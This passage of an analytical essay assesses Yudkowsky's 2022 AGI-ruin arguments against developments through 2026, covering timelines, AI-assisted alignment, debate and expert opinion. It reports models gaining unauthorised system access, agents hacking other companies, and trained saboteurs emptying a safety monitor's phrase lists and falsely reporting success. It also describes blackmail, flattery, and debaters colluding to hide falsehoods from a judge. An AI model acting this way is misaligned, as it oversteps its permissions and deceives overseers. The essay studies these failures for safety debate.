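The most telling case comes from summer 2026, when Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both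 faults in earlier public reports on its models but carried on, and they then caused trouble outside the laboratory.

Each of these decisions is defensible, because the expected harm was limited and a developer that withdrew every flawed model would have nothing to release. They don't show that managers would ignore evidence of a plot to kill everyone. But Yudkowsky's managers also had reasonable-sounding grounds for carrying on, and so far developers have more often published and managed warnings than stopped because of them. At OpenAI in July, the monitoring that could have given a warning wasn't running. Henry quotes the company as saying that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

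There is some evidence that people who found a dangerous model would act on it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations with the models. One researcher then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs, and he identified all five models correctly. He put the chance that the three were saboteurs above 97% and wrote that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". The automated auditor's summaries flagged only one of the three.

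That audit relied on watching the models' behaviour, and the models that committed sabotage hadn't learned to hide it. In one conversation, a model wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage the company. In another, a model that had to repair a safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases and reported that the repair was done. Such evidence is much easier to act on than a doubtful translation of activations. If interpretability gives only hints, managers will find its results easier to overrule, as Yudkowsky expected.

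He was less right that nobody would know what to do next. A warning now often leads to a fix when people can measure the fault. Anthropic cut Claude's blackmail rate with better training. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 began answering English questions in other languages, the translation tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on known failures, and the agents found better fixes than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

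Item 26 is about a harder case, in which the fault is a plan to deceive and the next system will be far more capable. Anthropic notes that it didn't test whether the agents' repairs would survive extensive further training by reward on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable. The tests it used to judge success are also only stand-ins for real misalignment. And a developer repairing deception has to consider whether the repair only hid the problem, a doubt that doesn't arise with a model that answers in the wrong language.

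Yudkowsky also wrote in item 26 that if DeepMind stopped, Facebook would destroy the world two years later. This assumes that a warning is useful only to the developer that finds it. Clear evidence that a model intended to kill people, if outsiders could check it, might persuade governments to stop the other developers too. Yudkowsky ruled that out in 2022 on political grounds. MIRI now wants governments to build an off switch, and interpretability could give them a reason to use it, so it has more of a purpose in MIRI's present strategy than it did in the June list. Whether anybody could produce such evidence in time depends on how quickly interpretability research advances compared with AI itself.

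## Timelines and the pace of alignment research

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2022 that alignment efforts were failing, they partly meant that researchers wouldn't finish before AGI arrived. A slow field could still succeed if AGI were a century away.

### How soon MIRI expected AGI

Neither of the two main 2022 posts gives a date, though both assume that existing companies such as DeepMind or Facebook could build the AI that kills everyone. Yudkowsky avoided dates on purpose. In December 2021 he published a long attack on forecasts that use the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI will need. He wrote that naming particular years was harmful, and that any probabilities he put into words might be worse than the intuitions behind them. But he admitted that he acted as if his median were well before 2050, which was roughly the median in Ajeya Cotra's forecast, the best known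 of that kind.

Yudkowsky once gave a year in a story he was drafting about how the world might end. *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, a collection of quotations from MIRI's published conversations, includes his remark that the draft showed how this might happen "if it started in 2025". In the story, Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, publishes a technique that trains very large networks about ten times faster and turns out to suit AIs that keep learning as they work. He described the draft as typical in the computing it involved but unrealistically dignified. He evidently thought three or four years was a reasonable gap to write about, though a date in a story isn't a forecast.

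MIRI gave its first timeline figures for a group of its staff after ChatGPT came out. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could reach a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when they expected AGI, as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the median answer was 9 years, which points to 2032, and the mean was 14.6. Most predicted less than ten years, but one person said 52. The median is the better guide to what the group thought, because that one answer raised the mean. MIRI didn't publish the number of answers, but if there were ten, leaving out the highest would lower the mean to 10.4.

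In the same update, MIRI explained that by "soon" it meant that AGI might well be only a few years away and no longer seemed likely to take thirty or more. By 2025 MIRI's timelines had shortened slightly. Bensinger and colleagues were uncomfortable ruling out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would have been moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They called the odds of aligning a superintelligence built in the next decade "extraordinarily low".

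These ranges are wide, but MIRI's verdict doesn't depend on narrow ones. If alignment takes several generations of researchers, as Bensinger and colleagues thought it might, it makes little difference whether AGI arrives in 2032 or 2045. The date would matter a great deal to someone who thinks alignment needs ten or fifteen more years.

### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to test part of their disagreement about takeoff with a bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which some of the world's best secondary school students attempt six very hard problems. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would perform at gold medal level by the 2025 contest. Christiano, who wrote up the bet the following February, put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest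 problem at any of the contests through 2025, and set a rule for identifying that problem.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, but they took up to three days on some problems, while students get nine hours for all six. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems within the students' time limit and scored 35, the gold threshold. Neither solved the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Yudkowsky therefore won the main wager, though Christiano was right to be more doubtful about the hardest problem.

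If we treat 8% and 16% as exact, the gold medal was twice as likely under Yudkowsky's forecast as under Christiano's, which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. Without a gold medal, Christiano would have gained only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, because both men had expected that outcome. Someone who initially trusted the two forecasts equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. This is a modest change, and Yudkowsky had also thought a gold medal unlikely.

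The wager shows that two people who took powerful AI very seriously both underestimated how quickly it would learn mathematics, one by more than the other. It is weak evidence about whether takeoff will be sudden, because a near miss in 2024 followed by a narrow success in 2025 looks fairly gradual. It is even weaker evidence about alignment. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject for AI, since computers can often check the answers. Progress there continued after the Olympiad, and by July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

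### The pace in late 2026

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade of work. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Wiblin (2026) recounts this in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and acknowledges that he had just finished explaining why experts' timelines were getting longer when the situation changed.

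The most-watched measurement of AI progress comes from METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then finds how long a task can be, in human working time, for an AI to complete it half of the time. Until the middle of 2024 that length doubled about every seven months. Since then it has doubled about every four, a rate that would make it eight times longer each year. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test them.

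Wiblin gave four reasons to be careful with this graph. The tasks are clearly specified and mostly involve code, which AI is best at. Coding is only one part of AI research, and people at the laboratories spend a shrinking share of their time on it. METR times people who have never seen the code before, and somebody who worked with it every day might be up to ten times faster. And a 50% success rate doesn't mean that trying twice is enough, because by METR's rule of thumb the AI always succeeds at a third of such tasks, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest.

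In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI published internal figures and said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the deadlines for both goals in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, so the company met the first on time by its own measurements.

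*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a sequel OpenAI published on 18 November, examined where agents succeed and fail. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the complex code that runs finished models.

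Compared with METR's figures, these make Wiblin's warnings look justified. AIs succeed about half the time on METR's tidy tasks that involve 12 to 24 hours of work, but in OpenAI's real research, agents reach that success rate only on tasks of two to four hours. The comparison is rough because the models and the ways of estimating time differ, but it suggests that real research is several times harder for AIs than the graph implies. If the length of the tasks AIs can do doubles every four months, though, even a tenfold gap would close in a little over a year.

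Forecasts still vary a lot. Two November interviews on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), cover much of the range. The second is a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI researchers, autumn 2023 | AGI | Median of 9 years, or about 2032 |
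| Christiano | Superintelligence by November 2027, if developers don't slow down | About 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AIs better than any human expert before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 |

Erdil disagrees with the other two mainly about whether AIs can improve themselves rapidly without more chips or more real-world data. In that scenario, better AIs find ways to get more out of the same computers, which produces still better AIs, and perhaps ten years of progress could happen in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect this soon. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a great deal.

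Christiano's estimate is the most striking, because in 2022 he was the leading critic of MIRI's picture of takeoff. He now puts the risk of AIs disempowering humanity within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. He recently joined OpenAI's board but gave this estimate as a private citizen. He still disagrees with MIRI about much else, but his views no longer support the argument that alignment researchers have plenty of time.

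Some of the people developing AI would like progress to be slower. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, on the weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have also signed a statement asking for an international effort to create ways to manage the speed of AI development.

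Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) described a different kind of delay in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2026 post marking a year since the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. By their account, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July, but OpenAI said little publicly until the end of July, and outsiders learned how serious it had been only in August. If AI becomes eight times more capable at some tasks in a year, its capability at those tasks would nearly double in the three months from May to August. Outside researchers would then be studying a failure of systems that OpenAI had already replaced.

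### Work that more people can't speed up

Short timelines would matter less if a larger field could do the same research in less time. In July 2022 Soares argued that adding people can't speed up some of it. Researchers can easily divide up tasks such as running many versions of an experiment, but other work has to happen in sequence because each question depends on understanding the answer to the last. He criticised researchers who accept faster AI progress because it brings more people and better systems to study. He thought they gained more work done in parallel but used up years needed for sequential thinking, which they couldn't get back.

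The numbers in the following example are only illustrative. Suppose alignment needs ten years of sequential work, followed by 300 researcher-years of work that people can share. With *n* researchers, it takes

10 + 300/*n* years.

A hundred people need 13 years and a thousand need 10.3. Going from 30 people to 100 saves seven years, but adding another 900 saves only 2.7, and no team, however large, can finish in less than ten. If they can do the shared work alongside the sequential work, 30 people can finish in ten years, and hiring more doesn't speed it up.

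If AGI arrives in nine years, the median in MIRI's poll, all of these teams will finish too late. With a two-year halt, the team of a thousand would finish in time, but doubling its size wouldn't be enough. This is a large part of why MIRI would rather delay AI than enlarge the field, and the reasoning holds even for someone who doesn't share Yudkowsky's low opinion of the people who might join.

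The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how many years of sequential work alignment requires, and Soares had no way to measure it. An estimate of three years instead of ten leads to a very different answer. Soares was extrapolating from MIRI's own experience, which involved a few people working on unusually abstract questions.

A commenter under *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* made a good case for the opposite view, that researchers might solve the technical problem of alignment within ten years. The commenter compared alignment to physics before special relativity. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, which Einstein took in a year when he also made several other major discoveries. Progress had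 looked impossibly slow from outside until someone started from different assumptions. The commenter guessed that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them had similar backgrounds.

If that's right, more people can shorten even the conceptual part, provided they think differently from one another. Suppose each independent researcher has a 1% chance a year of finding the missing idea. Twenty of them together have an 18% chance of finding it in a given year, and two hundred have an 87% chance. But if they all share the same mistaken assumption, two hundred may do no better than one. Physics has also had the other kind of delay. Einstein needed about ten more years to get from special to general relativity, and he had to learn new mathematics on the way.

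### Handing the research to AIs

An AI could help with both kinds of work. Developers can run many copies of it to do the work that can be divided, and a copy that thinks faster than a person can shorten the sequential work. In the example above, if AIs did eight of the ten sequential years at ten times human speed and people did the other two, the sequential work would take 2.8 years. This is the most important reply to Soares's argument, and most of the leading companies' hopes for alignment now depend on some version of it.

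In his June 2022 response to Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that rapid self-improvement needn't leave alignment behind, because AI would speed up alignment research as well. He thought AIs would soon be able to suggest ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, and that these abilities would appear in a small way long before AIs could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could do that, he thought, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He accepted that this didn't make the problem go away, because it didn't explain why AIs would succeed where people hadn't.

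In August 2022 Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's plan for alignment research. OpenAI would train AIs first with human feedback, then to help people judge the work of other AIs, and finally to do alignment research themselves. The plan rested on the belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers could spend more and more of their time reviewing. OpenAI also thought a system wouldn't need broad abilities or free access to the internet to be useful.

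The three men included the main objection in their own list of limitations, writing that the weakest AI able to help much with alignment might already be too dangerous to use before alignment is solved. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to carry out a similar plan within four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024, after its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left. In its September 2026 report, OpenAI still gave solving alignment as one reason for automating research, and said that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

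If alignment research starts out behind AI development, speeding up both equally won't let it finish first. Suppose that at the present pace developers would reach superintelligence in five years and alignment researchers would finish in twenty. If AIs make both groups ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in six months and alignment takes two years. The gap shrinks from fifteen years to eighteen months, but superintelligence still arrives first. AI helps alignment researchers finish in time only if it speeds up their work more than AI development, or if developers stop improving AI for long enough for existing AIs to do the safety research.

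There's some reason to fear that it will do the opposite. Wiblin writes that the amount of feedback a task gives seems to best predict how fast AI improves at it, because developers can train on whatever they can check automatically. Raising a model's benchmark score gives plenty of feedback, but there is almost none for working out whether a superintelligence would stay loyal. The AI agents that did so well at repairing alignment failures for Chen and colleagues were working on failures that people could measure. Research of that kind may soon go very fast while conceptual research hardly advances.

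Christiano seems to have become less comfortable with the plan without finding a better one. In his November interview with Patel, he said that stopping AIs from cheating for reward and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models. But he didn't think any single current approach was more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence, and he hoped AIs would work out the solution during the intelligence explosion. He wants the laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can stop others from stealing their models, since otherwise they couldn't risk slowing down when alignment research needed more time.

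### Whether people could check the answers

In items 28 to 30 of the June list, Yudkowsky argued that people can't make the work of an AI much smarter than themselves safe to use by inspecting that work first. He wrote that such an AI considers options people wouldn't think of, so they can't check everything it has considered (item 28). He added that its output has to pass through the real world before it has any effect, and that nobody understands the world well enough to predict every consequence by reading a plan (item 29).

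Item 30 connects this with the pivotal act. If people can't already carry out such an act, the AI must know something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore can't work out everything else those actions would do. If people can fully understand a plan's effects, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody could guarantee they understood all the effects of a plan even if it came from a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them. He concluded that an AI can't produce any output that people could check and then safely use to save the world.

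This argument is convincing about a long plan of action from an AI that may be hostile, but too strong as a claim about everything an AI might produce. A mathematical proof can take a genius years to find and a computer seconds to check, and people don't need to trust whoever wrote it. Item 28 says people can't foresee everything the AI could have done instead, but that is different from knowing that one answer is right.

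Alignment research falls between the two. An AI could prove a theorem about agents that accept shutdown, and people could be certain the proof was valid, but they would still have to judge whether the theorem's assumptions fit a real neural network. An experiment's result can be genuine and still not carry over to a smarter AI. Human experts already fail to settle these questions. Christiano and Yudkowsky each published a careful case in June 2022, and the thousands of knowledgeable people who read both didn't come to agree on who was right. If an AI had written one of the two posts, its supervisors would have had trouble deciding whether to reward it.

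OpenAI's reviewers could still benefit from AIs whose work they can't fully judge, for example if the AIs mostly pointed out mistakes the reviewers could then see for themselves. Researchers call this "scalable oversight". *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the problem as how to give useful feedback on work you couldn't do or check yourself, such as a long policy report that relies on science you don't understand. The proposed answer is to let other AIs help.

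### Yudkowsky and Irving on AI-assisted checking

Geoffrey Irving has worked on one such method since 2018, when he, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety by debate. Two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose an AI defends a false conclusion with an argument a million steps long, which no judge could read. Its opponent asks it to divide the argument into ten parts and say what each part establishes, then points to the part that contains the mistake. The first AI has to divide that part into ten, and so on. After six rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it. If the AI knows that its opponent will find the mistake, it has no reason to make the false argument.

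This answers item 28, because the judge never has to understand the whole argument or consider every alternative. But it assumes the opponent knows where the mistake is. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater can build a long argument that is wrong somewhere without either side knowing where. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but can only guess which part to attack. In their example, it would have a one-in-a-million chance of ending at the bad step, so the judge would nearly always see a correct step and reward the dishonest debater.

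Researchers have since tried to repair the method. Irving has listed conditions that a version must meet to resist this trick. For example, the first debater must know how to answer the claims correctly, and the argument must be stable, which roughly means that small errors in its parts don't change the conclusion. The million-step argument isn't stable if it needs every step. Even if each step were 99.9999% certain and independent of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be 37%. Ruling out such arguments blocks the trick, but it may also rule out some true conclusions that people know how to reach only by long chains of reasoning. Irving also wrote that most later oversight experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so their encouraging results don't show that it's rare in practice.

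Irving and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB et al., 2025) that debate would solve outer alignment if researchers also had a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees about exploration, meaning that the AI really tries out its options in training. An AI that deliberately avoided its best arguments would never receive the rewards meant to shape it. They add that continued training while the AI is in use could then deal with inner alignment well enough in settings where no single mistake is disastrous.

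Yudkowsky and Irving argued about this in person for ninety minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. By then Irving was chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs and holding a hand high or low to show how much they disagreed. When Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, Irving held his hand high. They then discussed Resolution's aims and talked in depth about scalable oversight.

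Their written positions explain why they would be so far apart on that opening question. Irving has a method with a list of missing pieces, each a research problem that somebody could perhaps solve. Yudkowsky doubts that the finished method would still work on AIs much smarter than the judge. In item 35 of the June list, he argued that sufficiently intelligent AIs set against one another would learn to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. Two debaters that both wanted the judge to believe a claim could agree not to mention that it was false. Training that rewards only the winner works against this but can't rule it out, because what an AI wants can differ from what it is rewarded for.

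Debate therefore looks more useful for AIs around human level, which may not yet be able to coordinate secretly and whose arguments people can still partly follow. OpenAI and Christiano want to hand alignment research to AIs at that level, so Irving needs a method that works long enough to find the next one, even if it wouldn't work on a superintelligence. But the condition that Hilton and colleagues attach, that no single mistake is disastrous, stops holding once people use the AIs' research to decide how to build a superintelligence and somebody builds it.

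## How other researchers judged the verdict, and whether evidence can test it

Like Irving, most specialists who recorded their views around 2022 disagreed with Yudkowsky. They accepted that AI could ruin the future, but thought this much less likely than MIRI's leaders did.

### How many specialists agreed

The best figures come from Bensinger's May 2021 survey. He sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied. Their median estimate of the chance of a drastically worse future because of misaligned AI was roughly 30%. Estimates ranged from single figures to 98%, and all five respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave estimates more than twice the median.

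People who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply, which would raise the figures. But half of the respondents answered about 30% or more, and those 22 people make up 19% of everyone Bensinger contacted. So a high estimate of the risk was at least a common minority view among specialists a year before the April post. MIRI's estimates were high even compared with other respondents' estimates.

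The survey predated the June list. In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, posted *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight members of the company's alignment team rated each item on the list from "agree" to "disagree". They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind.

| The team's reaction | Some of the items |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | AI won't stop at the human level (1). A misaligned superintelligence could easily take over (2). Abilities spread beyond the tasks developers want (8). Some problems appear only in dangerous settings (14). Training on the right signal doesn't instil the right goal (16). Accepting correction goes against the grain of pursuing a goal (23). |
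| Most disagreement | Somebody has to carry out a pivotal act (6). The only two kinds of aligned AI to aim for are both unworkable (24). People who needed others to point out the dangers are unlikely to do good alignment work (39). A world that survives has a plan (42). |
| Most divided | People can't just decide not to build AGI (4). No AI weak enough to be safe could carry out a pivotal act (7). Abilities generalise further than alignment (21). |

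The team mostly accepted Yudkowsky's account of the danger, and objected most to his claims about what people must do to survive it. They agreed that the period of acute danger has to end somehow, but most thought it unlikely that a small group would have to end it with a single action.

Eight people from one company can't represent a whole field, and the number of items they agreed with is weak evidence about the conclusion. Someone can accept that a misaligned superintelligence could take over, and that training might produce one, and still expect people to notice and fix the problem first. Krakovna later put the chance of AI causing extinction within 15 years at about 10%. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she attributed roughly 60% of her view to conceptual arguments and 40% to examples from real systems.

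People who followed the debate generally thought Christiano's position was more popular than Yudkowsky's. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) calls the two camps "Prosers" and "Poets", after "prosaic alignment", the attempt to align AIs built with existing methods. It counts Christiano and most safety researchers in industry as Prosers.

This matters more to MIRI now that it is asking governments for a halt. One commenter pointed out in 2026 that a treaty is more likely if technical experts support it. The commenter added that MIRI had convinced famous scientists that the risk was real, but not that an indefinite worldwide halt was a better plan than working as hard as possible on alignment.

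### Christiano's charge of overconfidence

Christiano ended *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with a judgement of the June list as a whole. He thought Yudkowsky raised many good considerations and had fairly clear arguments for them, but made confident assertions that went far beyond those arguments. He also thought the list contained little new evidence, and that Yudkowsky either reasoned from first principles or drew controversial conclusions from undisputed facts.

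Yudkowsky's use of evolution is one example. Everyone accepts that natural selection didn't make people want to maximise their genetic fitness, but Christiano thought animal breeding was a closer parallel to training an AI, because breeders deliberately choose the traits they want. He expected that breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction would work across roughly the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might not break down until their descendants were far beyond present human abilities. His conclusion is much more tentative than Yudkowsky's, but it still allows for an eventual breakdown.

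Christiano also pointed out that there can be many independent reasons for hope as well as for concern. Soares argued a month later that survival needs many things to go right, which makes failure the safer forecast. But if researchers have five independent approaches to alignment, each with a 20% chance of working, there is a 67% chance that at least one works. If all five depend on the same assumption, such as that good behaviour in training carries over to dangerous situations, the chance may be only 20%. Soares thought most plans shared a weakness of that kind.

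Christiano's most serious complaint was that Yudkowsky repeatedly identified something that matters in the long run and then simply asserted that it matters soon. For instance, Yudkowsky expected AIs to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. Christiano thought the first powerful AIs would be far too messy for that and would have to judge each other by their behaviour, as people do. He thought nobody could assess Yudkowsky's record, because his predictions were about some later stage.

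Christiano therefore asked for forecasts, reasoning that if the previous twenty years had given Yudkowsky good intuitions about AI, he should predict events better than people who didn't share them. Christiano offered to compete on any questions Yudkowsky thought would show this, or on a random set. He compared the two of them to mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem. Both hunches might come from long experience of proving things, but the mathematicians would settle the matter by looking for a proof.

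This is a fair demand. Yudkowsky had already accepted one such test, the Olympiad wager, but it wasn't about alignment.

### What good behaviour can show

In items 12 to 14, Yudkowsky argued that the worst problems will appear only once AIs are smart enough to be dangerous. If so, the good behaviour of today's AIs is only weak evidence against his verdict.

A reader defending this idea in 2026 used ReLU, the max(*x*, 0) function from Yudkowsky's story about neural networks. Suppose an AI's capability is *c* and it becomes dangerous above some threshold *T*. The danger is then

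max(*c* − *T*, 0).

If capability *c* starts 50 points below the threshold and rises by one point a month, the danger stays at zero for 50 months and then starts to grow. Capability never jumps, but people who look only at the danger can't tell beforehand whether the threshold is two months away or forty.

This counters the view that gradual progress is automatically safe. But real AIs below the threshold do misbehave in minor ways, as the blackmail tests showed, and people can learn from those failures. How useful the lessons are depends on whether serious failures will have the same causes.

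Good behaviour can also be weak evidence. Suppose a pessimistic theory gives an 80% chance that AIs at today's level behave about as well as they do, and an optimistic theory gives a 95% chance. Someone who gave the pessimistic theory a 50% chance should lower that to 46%, and someone who gave it 95% should lower that to 94%. It is a mistake not to change one's mind at all after years of good behaviour, but changing it only slightly may be reasonable.

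How much the evidence should change someone's mind depends on what they expected beforehand. In *genericmodel's Shortform*, a discussion from 2026, one participant had always expected training on human ratings to work for a good while, and so found its continued success only mildly encouraging. Another participant thought the evidence should also include how consistently AIs had kept up a friendly character and how rarely training had produced bizarre side effects. The rarity of side effects is stronger evidence against the views of anyone who expected them by now. It would be easier to tell who expected them if more people had written down their forecasts in 2022.

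### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused Yudkowsky and Soares of having a theory that nobody could refute. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and opened by noting that their critics expected this to destroy the world. They were replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes much the same case as the June list.

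Yudkowsky and Soares were making a claim about existing training methods, so Barnett and colleagues thought the pair's theory should predict something about AIs already trained with those methods. They didn't ask for a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they considered the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicted only what superintelligences would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares had written that an AI's friendliness is little evidence of its real goals, because developers train it until it sounds friendly. Barnett and colleagues replied that the same argument could be made about anybody. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, but nobody takes the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

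The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust coworkers partly because they have long experience of other humans, who have similar drives and rarely poison anyone. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could get away with taking over. The comparison also assumes that an AI's friendliness works like a person's, which the two sides disagree about.

In online material for the book, Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of AI misbehaviour that they thought fitted their theory, including Claude's blackmail and cheating, Grok's antisemitic outbursts, ChatGPT's flattery, and chatbots that had driven users into delusions. Barnett and colleagues answered that all of these are recognisably human faults. An AI that imitates Hitler, for example, is imitating a human, so the imitation doesn't show that it has alien desires. They added that such behaviour is rare.

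But if humanlike faults in present AIs count against the theory, it does make a prediction about those AIs, and Barnett and colleagues think the prediction has failed. The theory can't be both refuted by this evidence and impossible to refute. Their stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour by AIs as informative and good behaviour as uninformative.

That double standard is partly defensible. Developers train AIs to be friendly, so both theories predict that the AIs will mostly seem friendly. Misbehaviour that survives training is more surprising if AIs are easy to make nice, so it is stronger evidence than friendly behaviour. However, hundreds of millions of people use these systems, and even a well-aligned AI would probably produce some awful conversations at that scale, so a list of incidents is much weaker evidence than a measured rate.

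Other readers thought the essay asked for the wrong kind of evidence. One argued that if people can describe how an AI could deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry about an AI clever enough to find the same strategy. When researchers demonstrate such behaviour, critics dismiss the experiment as contrived, even though it was only meant to show that the behaviour is possible. Another reader pointed out that no existing AI could survive without people, so it would gain nothing from a plot to kill everyone. On this view, MIRI's theory predicts the absence of such plots.

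Another objection was that the argument about alien desires is a distraction, because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish desires would also be dangerous. That's a good reply to the point about Hitler, but it makes the problem look more familiar, since people have some experience keeping selfish humans in check.

Barnett and colleagues also asked why there should be a sharp line between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to simply switch off, but it can't take over the world, and they expected AIs to pass through a similar stage in which people could notice and correct problems. They cited the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, during which OpenAI never solved alignment but kept releasing models and fixing their faults, and the models became much more obedient.

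This shows that repeated correction works on AIs that can't prevent it. MIRI accepts that but says correction will eventually stop working. No experiment can safely test that claim, though it could still be true, and governments and companies still have to decide what to do. Confidence in the claim therefore has to come from the quality of the argument, and Christiano complained that the argument didn't justify so much confidence.

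Other parts of the verdict are easier to test. Researchers have checked whether training against a detector teaches an AI to hide its intentions, and the results largely supported Yudkowsky's prediction that it would. They have also measured how far alignment training carries over to new situations, and those results partly support each side.

### Forecasts that people could check

In September 2022 Yudkowsky made a forecast about interpretability on the prediction market Manifold. He asked whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would understand some useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to a commenter who recalled it in 2026, he bet the probability down to 25%. The deadline makes the forecast unusually easy to check, but the wording makes a "no" ambiguous. It could mean that interpretability had failed,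 or that it had succeeded and found only familiar ideas.

Soares has also given a time frame for his fears. In October 2026 he thought it more likely than not that humanity had less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Suppose he puts the chance at 55% and an optimist puts it at 5%. Survival to October 2036 is then about twice as likely on the optimist's forecast as on his, so if people are still around at that point, the odds in favour of Soares's view should roughly halve.

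That is still only one bit of evidence, after a ten-year wait. If Soares is right, nobody will be alive to confirm it. If governments halt AI development in the meantime, humanity's survival will be little evidence either way, because MIRI's claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence.

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed a nearer date and said that people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 still felt much as it had in June 2025. Valentine suspected that AGI would still seem just around the corner, as it had for years, and wanted to write this down in advance so that people couldn't forget it.

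Valentine admitted that "basically like it does today" was hard to define, and AI has since changed so much that few people would now describe the situation that way. It is reasonable to test, as the proposal does, whether warnings keep getting more urgent without anything happening. But even if Valentine had been right about 2028, that would have been evidence mainly against short timelines and wouldn't have shown that alignment was any easier.

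### The June list four years later

In spring 2026 a user of LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had published the June list, went through the list item by item. The user was not an alignment researcher and did not judge the last seven items, which were about the state of the field. They agreed with most of the rest but formed a distinctly negative impression of Yudkowsky's reasoning.

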